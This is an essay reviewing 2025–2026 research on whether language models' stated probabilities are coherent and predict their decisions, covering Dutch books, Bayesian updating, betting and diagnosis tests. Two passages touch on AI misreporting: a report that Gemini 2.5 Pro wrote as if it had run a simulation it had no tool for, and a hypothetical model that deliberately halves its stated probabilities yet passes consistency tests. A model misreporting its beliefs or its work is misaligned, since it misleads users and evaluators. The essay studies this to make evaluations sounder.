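In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting. In his setup, each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money for the bettor whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. At the tram prices, the bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each answer for a total of $1.05, later pays out exactly $1, and keeps five cents.

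If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can win in every case. The other half of the theorem is more useful for testing models. If no single distribution fits the prices, some combination of bets wins in every case, so a search over all possible bets finds every inconsistency in the list, including ones the researcher never thought of.

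Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measurement. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if that event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes $b_i$ on event $i$, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

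The bettor picks the stakes that maximize her worst-case profit. The formula limits the total stake because otherwise she could double her profit by doubling every bet.

In one case, a model gave three probabilities for a share's return the next day: 0.4000 for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 for a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 for either of these. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is less than the third. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a bet paying a third on each of the narrow ranges for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet paying a third on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, she collects a third and pays out a third. If it lands elsewhere, none of the bets pay. She keeps 0.0111 in every case.

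Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit also equals the smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts coherent. Raising the two narrow estimates by 0.0111 each and lowering the combined one by 0.0111 makes both sides about 0.8056, and the forecasts can't be made coherent if every change is smaller than 0.0111. So if the profit is 0.01, at least one forecast has to change by one percentage point or more.

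### Fourteen questions about one share

The study covers 100 stock-days, two shares on each of 50 trading dates in late 2025. For each one, Andrews and Sarkar gave a model the previous 60 daily returns without the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be formed from them, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. With all the variations, they sent 365,100 queries to 15 models.

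GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. To become coherent, GPT-OSS's forecasts needed to move by about a fifth of a percentage point and Mistral's by about 20 points. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding can't explain even the smaller figure. But a fifth of a point is far less than the several points by which some models' answers vary when Jhang repeats a question, and it would be odd to deny that a person had a view because her estimates were that far apart. Mistral's 20 points are much harder to reconcile with having a view.

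More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But the accuracy differences were small, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied by a factor of nearly 100. The correlation doesn't establish that the more coherent models had firmer beliefs, because a model that often miscalculates will be both less coherent and less accurate.

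The incoherence in the example above may come from a counting error rather than conflicting opinions about the share. The model was given 60 past returns, and 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. It appears to have counted the days in each range, and since 24 and 23 make 47, at least one of its counts was wrong. Two variations of the experiment fit this explanation. Incoherence fell when the prompt supplied the counts for the four ranges, and rose sharply when the model was told to count them itself.

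GPT-OSS gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, and averaging the runs before looking for bets improved coherence only modestly. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence. Their result rules out noise that shifts every answer a little, but occasional slips could still matter. If the other 5% of questions were spread at random, about half of the stock-days ($1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$) would include at least one answer that changed between runs. Averaging would only shrink a slip in one run out of five to a fifth of its size, so the profit from the averaged answers would equal the average profit across one bad run and four good ones.

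Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS became less coherent when the prompt included a user's remark unrelated to the share, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of having had coffee that morning. Most of the seven remarks they tried raised incoherence, some of them about tenfold. The largest increases came from a statement that the user felt optimistic and an admission that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

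A model might reasonably treat a user's optimism as weak evidence about a share, but if it raises some probabilities, it should lower others to match. The gut feeling of 70% accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. If a model moves towards 70% on both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities will add up to more than 100%.

Relevant information also made the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company had a small effect, and adding a news headline had a large one. Questions about a single day's return two to ten years ahead produced profits of 0.007 to 0.008, about four times the usual level. People who ask a chatbot for a forecast usually ask about named companies, politicians and countries in the news, and seldom supply a column of 60 numbers, so GPT-OSS's 0.002 is probably close to a best case.

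Incoherence also grew when the questions linked two shares or several days. Some of that increase is built into the measure, since the best bet against a longer list always earns at least as much as the best bet against part of it. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared lists of equal length. Those with tighter logical links still allowed higher profits, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days. Tighter links give errors more ways to show up, so the higher profits don't mean that the model's individual estimates were worse.

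### Opposites in separate conversations

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used 30 sets of related questions about politics, business and war, which were more like the questions people ask. Ten sets contained a question and its opposite, ten contained questions about a series of six thresholds, and ten contained two wordings of the same question. They put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B in separate chats. For almost every combination of model and question type, the model contradicted itself in more than half of the sets. The table shows some of Gemini's answers.

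| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
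| Will an India–Pakistan conflict kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

The rate of contradictions is weaker evidence against stable beliefs than it seems, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. Suppose a model has a definite credence, but each answer is equally likely to be five points too low, exactly right or five points too high. It would then fail two thirds of the tests that check whether its answers for an event and its opposite sum to 100%. A series of six thresholds gives it even more chances to fail. Some of the rewordings are also not quite equivalent. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the second is whether they will "strike down" those restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

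The size of a contradiction matters more than its existence. Gemini's probabilities for the presidential election add up to 105%, which could easily be noise around a belief of about 48%. Noise is a less plausible explanation for its total of 123% for Taiwan, or for a probability that rises 20 points when the question about Donbass requires Russia to hold more territory.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured how far models' probabilities were from fitting together and compared the gaps with noise. They asked models to classify texts, for example by whether one statement follows from another. In 480 pairs of questions, they asked whether a label applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities should sum to 100%. When they took Qwen3.8-27B's answers from its token probabilities for "yes" and "no", with reasoning turned off, the sum was off by 29 percentage points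 on average. When the same model wrote out its probabilities, the sum was off by 12 points on average.

The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" on both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs, while its written numbers tended to add up to too much. If one credence lay behind both sets of numbers, at least one of the methods distorted it badly. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's underlying judgment can't explain all of the incoherence, because some of it comes from how the answer is read out.

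The problem remains when a model returns probabilities instead of text. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that does this, and its paired probabilities were off by 6.4 points. That is much less than Qwen's error, but about five times what random variation between Jev's repeated answers would produce.

### Updating on new evidence

A coherent reasoner's probabilities should also fit together before and after it learns something. Bayes' rule says how. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker then mentions preferring social observers. For any two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, the rule requires

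$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the model's probabilities shift towards Austen after the remark. The right side is how far they should shift, given how much more probable the model rates the remark coming from an Austen reader than from a Shakespeare reader. Imran and colleagues measured each quantity in a separate run, using token probabilities, and calculated the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 cases.

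The correlation rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation, and all the models moved too little on average. Llama 3.1 8B moved about 0.46 times as far as it should have, so evidence that should raise its probability from 50% to 80% would raise it to about 65%.

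It is also doubtful that this test measures beliefs. The probabilities are for text, such as the chance that someone who has just mentioned social observers will write "Jane Austen" next. A program that predicted text perfectly would pass without having an opinion about anyone's favourite author. Imran and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether token probabilities are a good proxy for beliefs that guide action.

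Filbry and colleagues gave newer models a problem with a definite right answer. They invented types of protein, told the models how measurements varied for each type, and asked how likely each type was after one or more measurements. In one case, the correct answer was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% with reasoning turned off, but got both numbers exactly right with reasoning on.

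In its written reasoning, Gemma calculates the answer by copying out the formula for the normal curve, inserting the numbers for each protein, and applying Bayes' rule line by line. In a harder version that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as if it had run a simulation, although it had no tool for running one, and put 84.7% on a protein whose correct probability was about 26%. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 26.6%. The models have a useful ability to calculate, but the results give no evidence about whether they had credences of their own, because the prompt supplied every probability the calculation needed.

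Filbry and colleagues' second task, the game of twenty questions, relied more on the model's own judgments. They took a model's judgment of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far and compared it with what the model's separate judgments about each question implied. The two agreed much better when models reasoned, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, they used token probabilities for models without reasoning and written probabilities for models with it. This difference may explain some of the improvement, since switching between those two methods more than halved Qwen's errors in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

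### One belief, badly reported?

When a model's answers don't fit together, there may be no single belief behind them, or there may be one that the answers reflect imperfectly. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that incoherent answers refute only the combined claim that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the measurement captures them faithfully. They suggest attributing the incoherence to the beliefs if the measurement passes separate tests of faithfulness, such as giving the same result for paraphrases of the question.

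Matta and colleagues' main finding doesn't meet that condition. They sampled 16 answers to each question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident about a two-step question than about the second step alone, even though the prompt for the second step supplied the answer to the first. They call this genuine incoherence in the model. But the same measure changed by an average of 16 points between paraphrases, so by their own standard the apparent incoherence could come from the measurement.

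People's probabilities often don't fit together either. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans whom earlier researchers had questioned shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person estimated Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning a state. On average, the sum of the two estimates was 25 points away from 100%. In 58.5% of their judgments about two results together, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, people rated both happening as more likely than at least one of them alone. GPT-5 did this in 18.8% of its judgments, and its probabilities for the two candidates summed to almost exactly 100%.

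Some psychologists think that people's underlying probabilities are coherent and that noise enters when they turn them into answers. In a simple version of this theory, noise pulls answers towards 50%, so that an underlying probability $p$ comes out on average as

$$r = (1-2d)\,p + d$$

where $d$ is the amount of noise. For an event and its opposite, the average answers still sum to 1. For three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, they sum to $1+d$. The theory therefore predicts that opposites will fit together on average and that longer lists will sum to too much.

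Jev's answers partly follow this pattern. When Li and colleagues asked about three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14, which corresponds to $d = 0.14$. The formula predicts that Jev's answers to "either Y or Z" will be 4.7 points too low on average, and they were 4.3 points too low. But its answers to "not X", which describes the same event, were 0.7 points too high on average. One coherent belief with a pull towards the middle could explain the first result, but not why Jev answered differently when the same event was described in two ways.

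The best evidence about noise in a strong forecaster comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it questions from a public forecasting benchmark, along with related questions written by another model. The probabilities of two opposite outcomes should sum to 100%, but GPT-5.1's average squared error on such pairs was 0.047, a typical gap of about 22 points. Averaging ten runs of each forecast reduced the squared error by 76%. If the errors had been purely random and independent, it would have fallen by 90%, so most of GPT-5.1's inconsistency on opposites was variation from run to run.

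For lists of three or more outcomes, averaging removed only 21% of the squared error. Yuan and colleagues got about the same reduction by scaling every forecast towards zero, which suggests that the sums were mostly too high. The theory of noisy reports predicts roughly this, but the constructed-answer view can explain it just as well. If a question about one candidate makes the model give more weight to reasons why that candidate might win, then separate questions about five candidates will give each of them too high a probability.

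Incoherence on this scale can't settle whether a model has a belief, but it does limit how precise the belief could be. If asking GPT-5.1 about the opposite event would have given an answer 20 points away, then asking it once for a percentage gives at most a rough range. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by averaging many runs and then changing the description of the event. Averaging would remove random noise, but an effect of the description would remain, as it did with Jev's two ways of saying "not X".

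### Coherence on request

Incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, and what remained was about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with looser logical relations increased it. In Filbry and colleagues' experiment, moving the questions into one chat reduced contradictions to 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4.

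GPT-5 had similar help with its near-perfect sums in the election study. Imannezhad and colleagues kept its last seven answers in its context and asked the six questions about single states first, so Trump's chance in Ohio was still in the context when GPT-5 gave Biden's.

Filbry and colleagues interpret the difference between one chat and several as a sign that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that separate chats share. They seem right that models can apply the rules. The lack of a shared representation is plausible for some questions, but noise between runs could also produce many of the contradictions across chats, since a model that can see its earlier answer can correct for noise.

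When a model gives coherent probabilities within one chat, it may only be subtracting its first answer from 100% to get the second. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade Taiwan and an 88% chance that it would not. Suppose Gemini were asked both questions in one chat, gave the same answer to the first question as it did in the separate chats, and subtracted to get the second. It would put the chance of a blockade at 35% if asked about a blockade first, but at 12% if asked the opposite question first. Both pairs of answers would add up to 100%, yet they would differ by 23 points on the chance of a blockade.

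Researchers could detect subtraction by reversing the order of the questions and checking whether the numbers stay the same. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled their 14 questions, but their measure checks each list for coherence separately and doesn't compare lists. Subtraction isn't evidence against a belief, since a person who thinks there is a 35% chance of a blockade also gets the 65% chance of no blockade by subtracting. But if the model has a belief, the first number must come from it, and the second adds hardly any evidence for it.

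Asking a model related questions together doesn't always make its probabilities more consistent. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, its error on opposites stayed at 6.4 points. Asking questions together helps only if the model uses one answer to produce another.

Developers can also train for coherence. Yuan and colleagues left GPT-5.1 unchanged and trained a second model, a version of Qwen3.6, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. Qwen received GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasons for a group of related questions. The training rewarded it for accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. On new questions, the squared error on opposites fell by 89%, corresponding to a drop in the typical gap from about 22 points to 7, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138.

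Yuan and colleagues' comparisons indicate that the gain in accuracy did not come from coherence. When they told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score got 4% worse. A version of the trained model that received no reward for coherence improved accuracy by 9.7%, slightly more than the full version's 9.3%. Without GPT-5.1's written reasons, the gain shrank to 2.7%.

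In their invented election example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. Changing both to 45% makes them coherent but may make the better forecast less accurate. Someone who reads the forecaster's reasons can at least judge which estimate is better supported.

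Coherence would be better evidence of a belief if it held across separate conversations, on questions where the model has no formula to apply. GPT-OSS's gap of a fifth of a point came from separate conversations, but the task gave it 60 numbers to count, and any two people who counted correctly would agree as closely. Even if a model's probabilities fit together without such help, its decisions might not follow them.

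## Whether stated numbers predict what a model does

Researchers can check whether a model's stated numbers predict what it does by asking it for a probability and then giving it a decision that should depend on that probability. If a person says that rain is 90% likely and then hangs her washing outside, we have reason to doubt that she believes the number. On the reported-belief view, the model's decision should follow from its stated probability, while on the constructed-answer view the two may be largely unrelated. This is the most direct test for interpretationists, who hold that a system's beliefs are whatever best explains its behavior.

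### Why one choice proves little

In the invented tram example, the model gives a 30% chance of a June opening and then declines a bet that is worth taking at that probability. Yet 30% may still be its actual estimate. It could have declined because it is averse to risk, because its training made it reluctant to gamble, or because the dollars were imaginary.

Medical decisions raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model must decide whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, which it thinks the patient has with probability $p$. If missing a sick patient costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, screening is the better choice when

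$$p \ge \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If the model states a 15% chance of disease and recommends screening, it may be acting on that 15% and treating a missed case as at least six times as bad as a false alarm. Or it may be acting on a much higher probability than it stated. One decision can't show which, because it depends on both the probability and how the model weighs the two errors.

Economists who study people's beliefs usually assume that people prefer more money to less, and often pay them for accurate forecasts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a similar assumption about a model is hard to justify and that researchers can't credibly offer a model a reward. But testing whether a model acts on its stated beliefs still requires some standard of rationality because, as Wilder notes, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences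 can explain any behavior. Researchers have either stated the payoffs in the prompt and checked whether the model acted on them, or looked for patterns that should appear whatever the model prefers.

### Bets against their own forecasts

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models the payoffs of their bets. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 questions from Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They took each model's probability from its written answer or its token probabilities. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the market's probability, $100 to bet with, and a utility function to maximize.

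A model should bet on Yes when its own probability $p$ is above the market's probability $m$, and on No when it is below. If the model is maximizing the expected logarithm of its money, the share of its capital to bet on Yes is

$$f = \frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

The market gave 45.4% for the revenue question, so a model that believed 55.4% should have bet $18.30 on Yes.

The models often bet against their own forecasts, and the GPT models did so more than half the time. No model bet in the direction of its forecast more than 79% of the time under any combination of methods.

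The models saw the market price only when they had to bet, and a sensible forecaster would learn from it. But a model that moved its forecast only part of the way towards the price should still bet in the same direction, but bet less. A model that accepted the price completely would have no reason to prefer either side, and since the prompt required a bet, its choice would be arbitrary. That could explain a match rate of about 50%, but not one well below it.

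Some models may have bet on the outcome they thought more likely instead of the one the market underpriced. A model that gives Yes a 40% chance when the market price implies 30% should bet on Yes, even though No is more likely. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25%, but this check would not reveal the mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

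The sides a model bet on under one utility function correlated at about 85–90% with the sides it bet on under the other, so something fairly stable guided its bets. This could have been a belief that its stated forecasts failed to capture, or a crude rule such as backing the favorite.

Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than unsure ones. They scored this from 1, if the chance of defending an answer always rose with confidence, to −1, if it always fell. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured its confidence by token probabilities, which means it was generally more likely to give up answers it was surer of. It scored 0.64, a fairly sensible result, when they measured confidence by how often 100 sampled answers agreed.

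A researcher who used only one of these measures could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about Llama's consistency. Choosing the better-calibrated measure doesn't solve this, because written confidence was on average much better calibrated than token probabilities but predicted the models' actions less well. Pal and colleagues think the methods probably miss part of whatever confidence the models act on, and that the models may not have a fixed confidence to measure.

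### Penalties and paid work

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and got nothing if it declined to answer. It should therefore have answered only if its confidence was at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a one-point penalty, 91% for ten points and 99% for a hundred.

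On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models answered almost everything whatever the penalty. GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51% under penalties that justified answering only at 91% or above, and its choices to answer or decline matched what its stated confidence justified only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues had a simple program decline for the model whenever its stated confidence was too low, the model's average loss almost disappeared. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model had not used, and explicitly instructing the model to use it made almost no difference.

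Most of the ten models were small or fast ones from 2025, though even Gemini 3 Flash, among the newest, matched its stated confidence only 40% of the time. These results are stronger evidence that models fail to stay silent when unsure than that their stated confidence is false. The models may not have been trying to maximize the points described in the prompt. Similarly, a pupil whose teachers have always rewarded an attempt may guess on every question, even in an exam with penalties, and still know which answers are guesses.

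Models' decisions looked much more rational in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), which offered them a series of nine coding contracts. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and a model had a 50% chance of being able to do the work. The models consistently overestimated their chances, but they accepted or declined contracts much as an expected-utility maximizer with the same estimates would.

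However, Barkan and colleagues had to estimate each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. After learning from its failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts, but its stated chance of success fell much less. The researchers interpret this as strong risk aversion, but Claude's expectations may have fallen as sharply as its acceptance rate without its stated numbers showing the full drop. Because the fitted preferences can account for a gap between stated numbers and choices, a good fit is only modest evidence that the numbers reflect what the model expects.

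### Two tests that leave preferences open

Yamin and colleagues avoid both problems because they neither tell the model what preferences to have nor estimate its preferences. They consider a broad class of nearly rational agents, which tend to choose actions with higher expected utility but may choose partly at random or stick to a default. They then ask what must be true of any such agent if its stated probability is the one it believes. Their one important restriction is that the agent's utility can depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, a researcher could explain any decision by a preference tied to the evidence, such as a preference for diagnosing men over 50.

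Two conditions follow. The first is that the decision should carry no information about the truth beyond what the stated number already carries. In symbols,

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

which says that the action $a$ and the true state $\theta$ are independent once we know the stated probability $p$. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill in separate conversations. If 20 of those 40 turn out to be ill, but only 10 of the other 60, the decisions have distinguished between patients to whom the model gave the same number. The model knew something relevant that it left out of its 30%.

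The second condition is that choices should shift consistently in one direction as the stated number rises. A model should diagnose illness more often at 60% than at 30%, and more often at 30% than at 10%. A model that gave random numbers and made random diagnoses would fail this condition, but it would satisfy the first, because neither its numbers nor its diagnoses would carry any information.

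Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, fever, and colic in crying infants. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each got 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. They stated their probabilities and made their decisions in separate conversations, so they couldn't adjust one to match the other.

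All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as an input. The table shows how much the decision reduced the program's squared error, and on how many of the four tasks each model clearly passed the second test.

| Model | Average reduction in error | Reduction for heart disease | Tasks with clearly ordered choices |
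|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% | 2 |

The failures were small on average for every model except Llama, but some on heart disease were sizable. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were inconclusive, and Llama clearly failed on fever. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

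A model can fail the first test without concealing anything. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a request for a probability, the answers typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 20% for one patient and 40% for another but, because its answers vary, states 30% for both. If it then diagnoses only the second patient, its decision reflects a difference that was missing from its stated numbers. In this case, the model has beliefs and acts on them, and it reports them honestly but imprecisely.

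Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were coherent. To pass, its probability for a patient had to equal the average of its probabilities after learning one more fact, weighted by the probability it assigned to each version of that fact. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So the contradictions that Andrews and Sarkar and others found between related probabilities don't establish that the numbers are useless for predicting decisions.

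### Why passing would not rule out misreporting

If a model passed both tests, its answers and decisions would look exactly like those of some nearly rational agent that sincerely held the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues stress that the model might still be misreporting on purpose.

For example, suppose a model diagnoses illness whenever it believes the probability is at least 50%, but halves every probability before stating it, so that 80% becomes "40%" and 50% becomes "25%". Halving loses no information and keeps patients in the same order, so the model passes both tests. An observer who sees it diagnose illness from a stated 25% upwards concludes that it treats a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually treats the two as equally bad.

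Even a model that reported 1 − p in place of each probability p could pass the tests, if the observer was willing to believe that it preferred to diagnose healthy people. Nobody would accept that explanation for a medical model, but the tests don't exclude it, because they assume nothing about the model's preferences. To detect that a model had halved its probabilities, a researcher would need to know its real preferences or compare its numbers with outcomes. The comparison would show that the numbers were too low, but a model that was overoptimistic and reported its beliefs accurately would produce the same pattern.

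### One latent belief behind 16 answers

If each answer is a noisy report of a belief, asking many questions about the same case should measure the belief more accurately than asking one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. One question asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to choose a verbal or numerical range, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision.

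Smolin and Wilder assume that a single latent belief $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability scatters around it:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi)$$

This distribution has an average of $z$, and a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. If $z$ is 30% and $\phi$ is 20, for example, the stated numbers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For each yes-or-no question $j$, the chance of a yes depends on $z$ through

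$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ always positive, so a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. The two constants determine the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply its answers change around that threshold. Take a threshold of 20% and a case where the latent belief is one third. With $\beta_j = 1$, the model says yes 67% of the time, and with $\beta_j = 4$ it does so 94% of the time. The strongest models came closest to a sharp threshold, while weak models' answers changed gradually and with a lot of noise.

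Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. If a single belief underlies all the answers, both sets of predictions should be accurate.

For the most capable models, when two cases got different answers to a question, the predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version with two latent numbers per case predicted no better, so there was no sign that probability judgments and decisions came from separate dispositions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

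For someone who wants to know whether to ask a model for a number, the most useful result is how much the stated probability reveals by itself. Smolin and Wilder predicted each answer once from all the others and once from the stated probability alone. They then compared how far each method beat guessing. If the full set of answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the single number ranked 87%, the number would recover

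$$\frac{0.87 - 0.5}{0.90 - 0.5} = 92.5\%$$

of the predictive performance. In the best models, the actual figure was over 90%. In weak models it was much lower, even though the full set of answers already predicted less.

This is the best evidence so far for the reported-belief view, at least for strong models. A number that predicts a dozen decisions from separate conversations is hard to dismiss as text that happened to fit one prompt. But the prompts for the number and for the other 15 questions all told the models to write out their reasoning first. The result therefore doesn't establish that a "number only" reply would predict decisions equally well. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's stated probability can depend on which line of reasoning it happened to write.

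Noise probably explains part of the failures in the earlier medical tests too. In the most capable models, a decision revealed little about the truth beyond what the latent belief did, with an average violation below 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. However, Smolin and Wilder inferred that belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing. The inferred belief therefore already included some of the decision's extra information, which makes this test easier to pass than the one all 16 combinations had failed.

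### A threshold, a bet and a cost

Predicting a decision is a lower standard than agreeing with it. If a model always said 10% for patients it treated as having a 40% risk, an observer could learn the pattern and predict its decisions perfectly, but a doctor who took the 10% literally would be badly misled. Smolin and Wilder therefore checked whether the models' decisions made sense given the numbers, using three descriptions of the same choice:

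- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, when a missed case costs 4 times as much as a false alarm.

The bet has an expected gain of $4p - (1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 20\%$. In the third description, the expected cost is $4p$ without screening and $1-p$ with it, and these are also equal at 20%. Someone who wants only to maximize points or minimize costs should therefore say yes in all three cases if her probability is above 20%, and no if it is below. Smolin and Wilder repeated the comparison for thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

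GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper shows, came closest to the instructed thresholds under all three descriptions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical or social decision. So if one of these models answers 25% and then declines the bet above, that doesn't show the 25% was insincere. The model might have accepted the same risk if the prompt had mentioned missed cases instead of points.

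A reluctance to bet isn't necessarily irrational, because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, risk aversion could explain it. They suggest that weaker models have something like degrees of belief, since one latent number still explains how their choices vary under each description, but don't hold these beliefs as probabilities. Similarly, an experienced nurse may be good at telling which of two patients is in more danger, and act on that, without being able to say whether either patient's risk is above 20%.

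That explanation is reasonable for models whose answers are at least fairly predictable, but less convincing for the weakest models, whose answers the latent belief predicted poorly to begin with.

### Training models to act on their numbers

In October 2026, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried to make small models' decisions follow from their stated beliefs (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*). They used six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and cases from 20 domains, including medicine, finance and education. In one case, a model had to estimate the probability that a student would drop out and decide whether to offer support. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who dropped out, so the model should have offered support if its estimate was at least 9.1%.

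Unlike in the earlier medical tests, the model gave its probability and its decision in the same reply. Without written reasoning, every untrained model still contradicted its stated probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions, even though giving both together should have made consistency easy. Adding payoffs to a prompt that had contained only the evidence also moved a model's probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than random variation would explain, although the payoffs had no bearing on whether the student would drop out.

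Written reasoning considerably reduced the three best models' contradictions, to 5–8%. This suggests that many of the original contradictions were arithmetic failures rather than signs that the models secretly believed something else.

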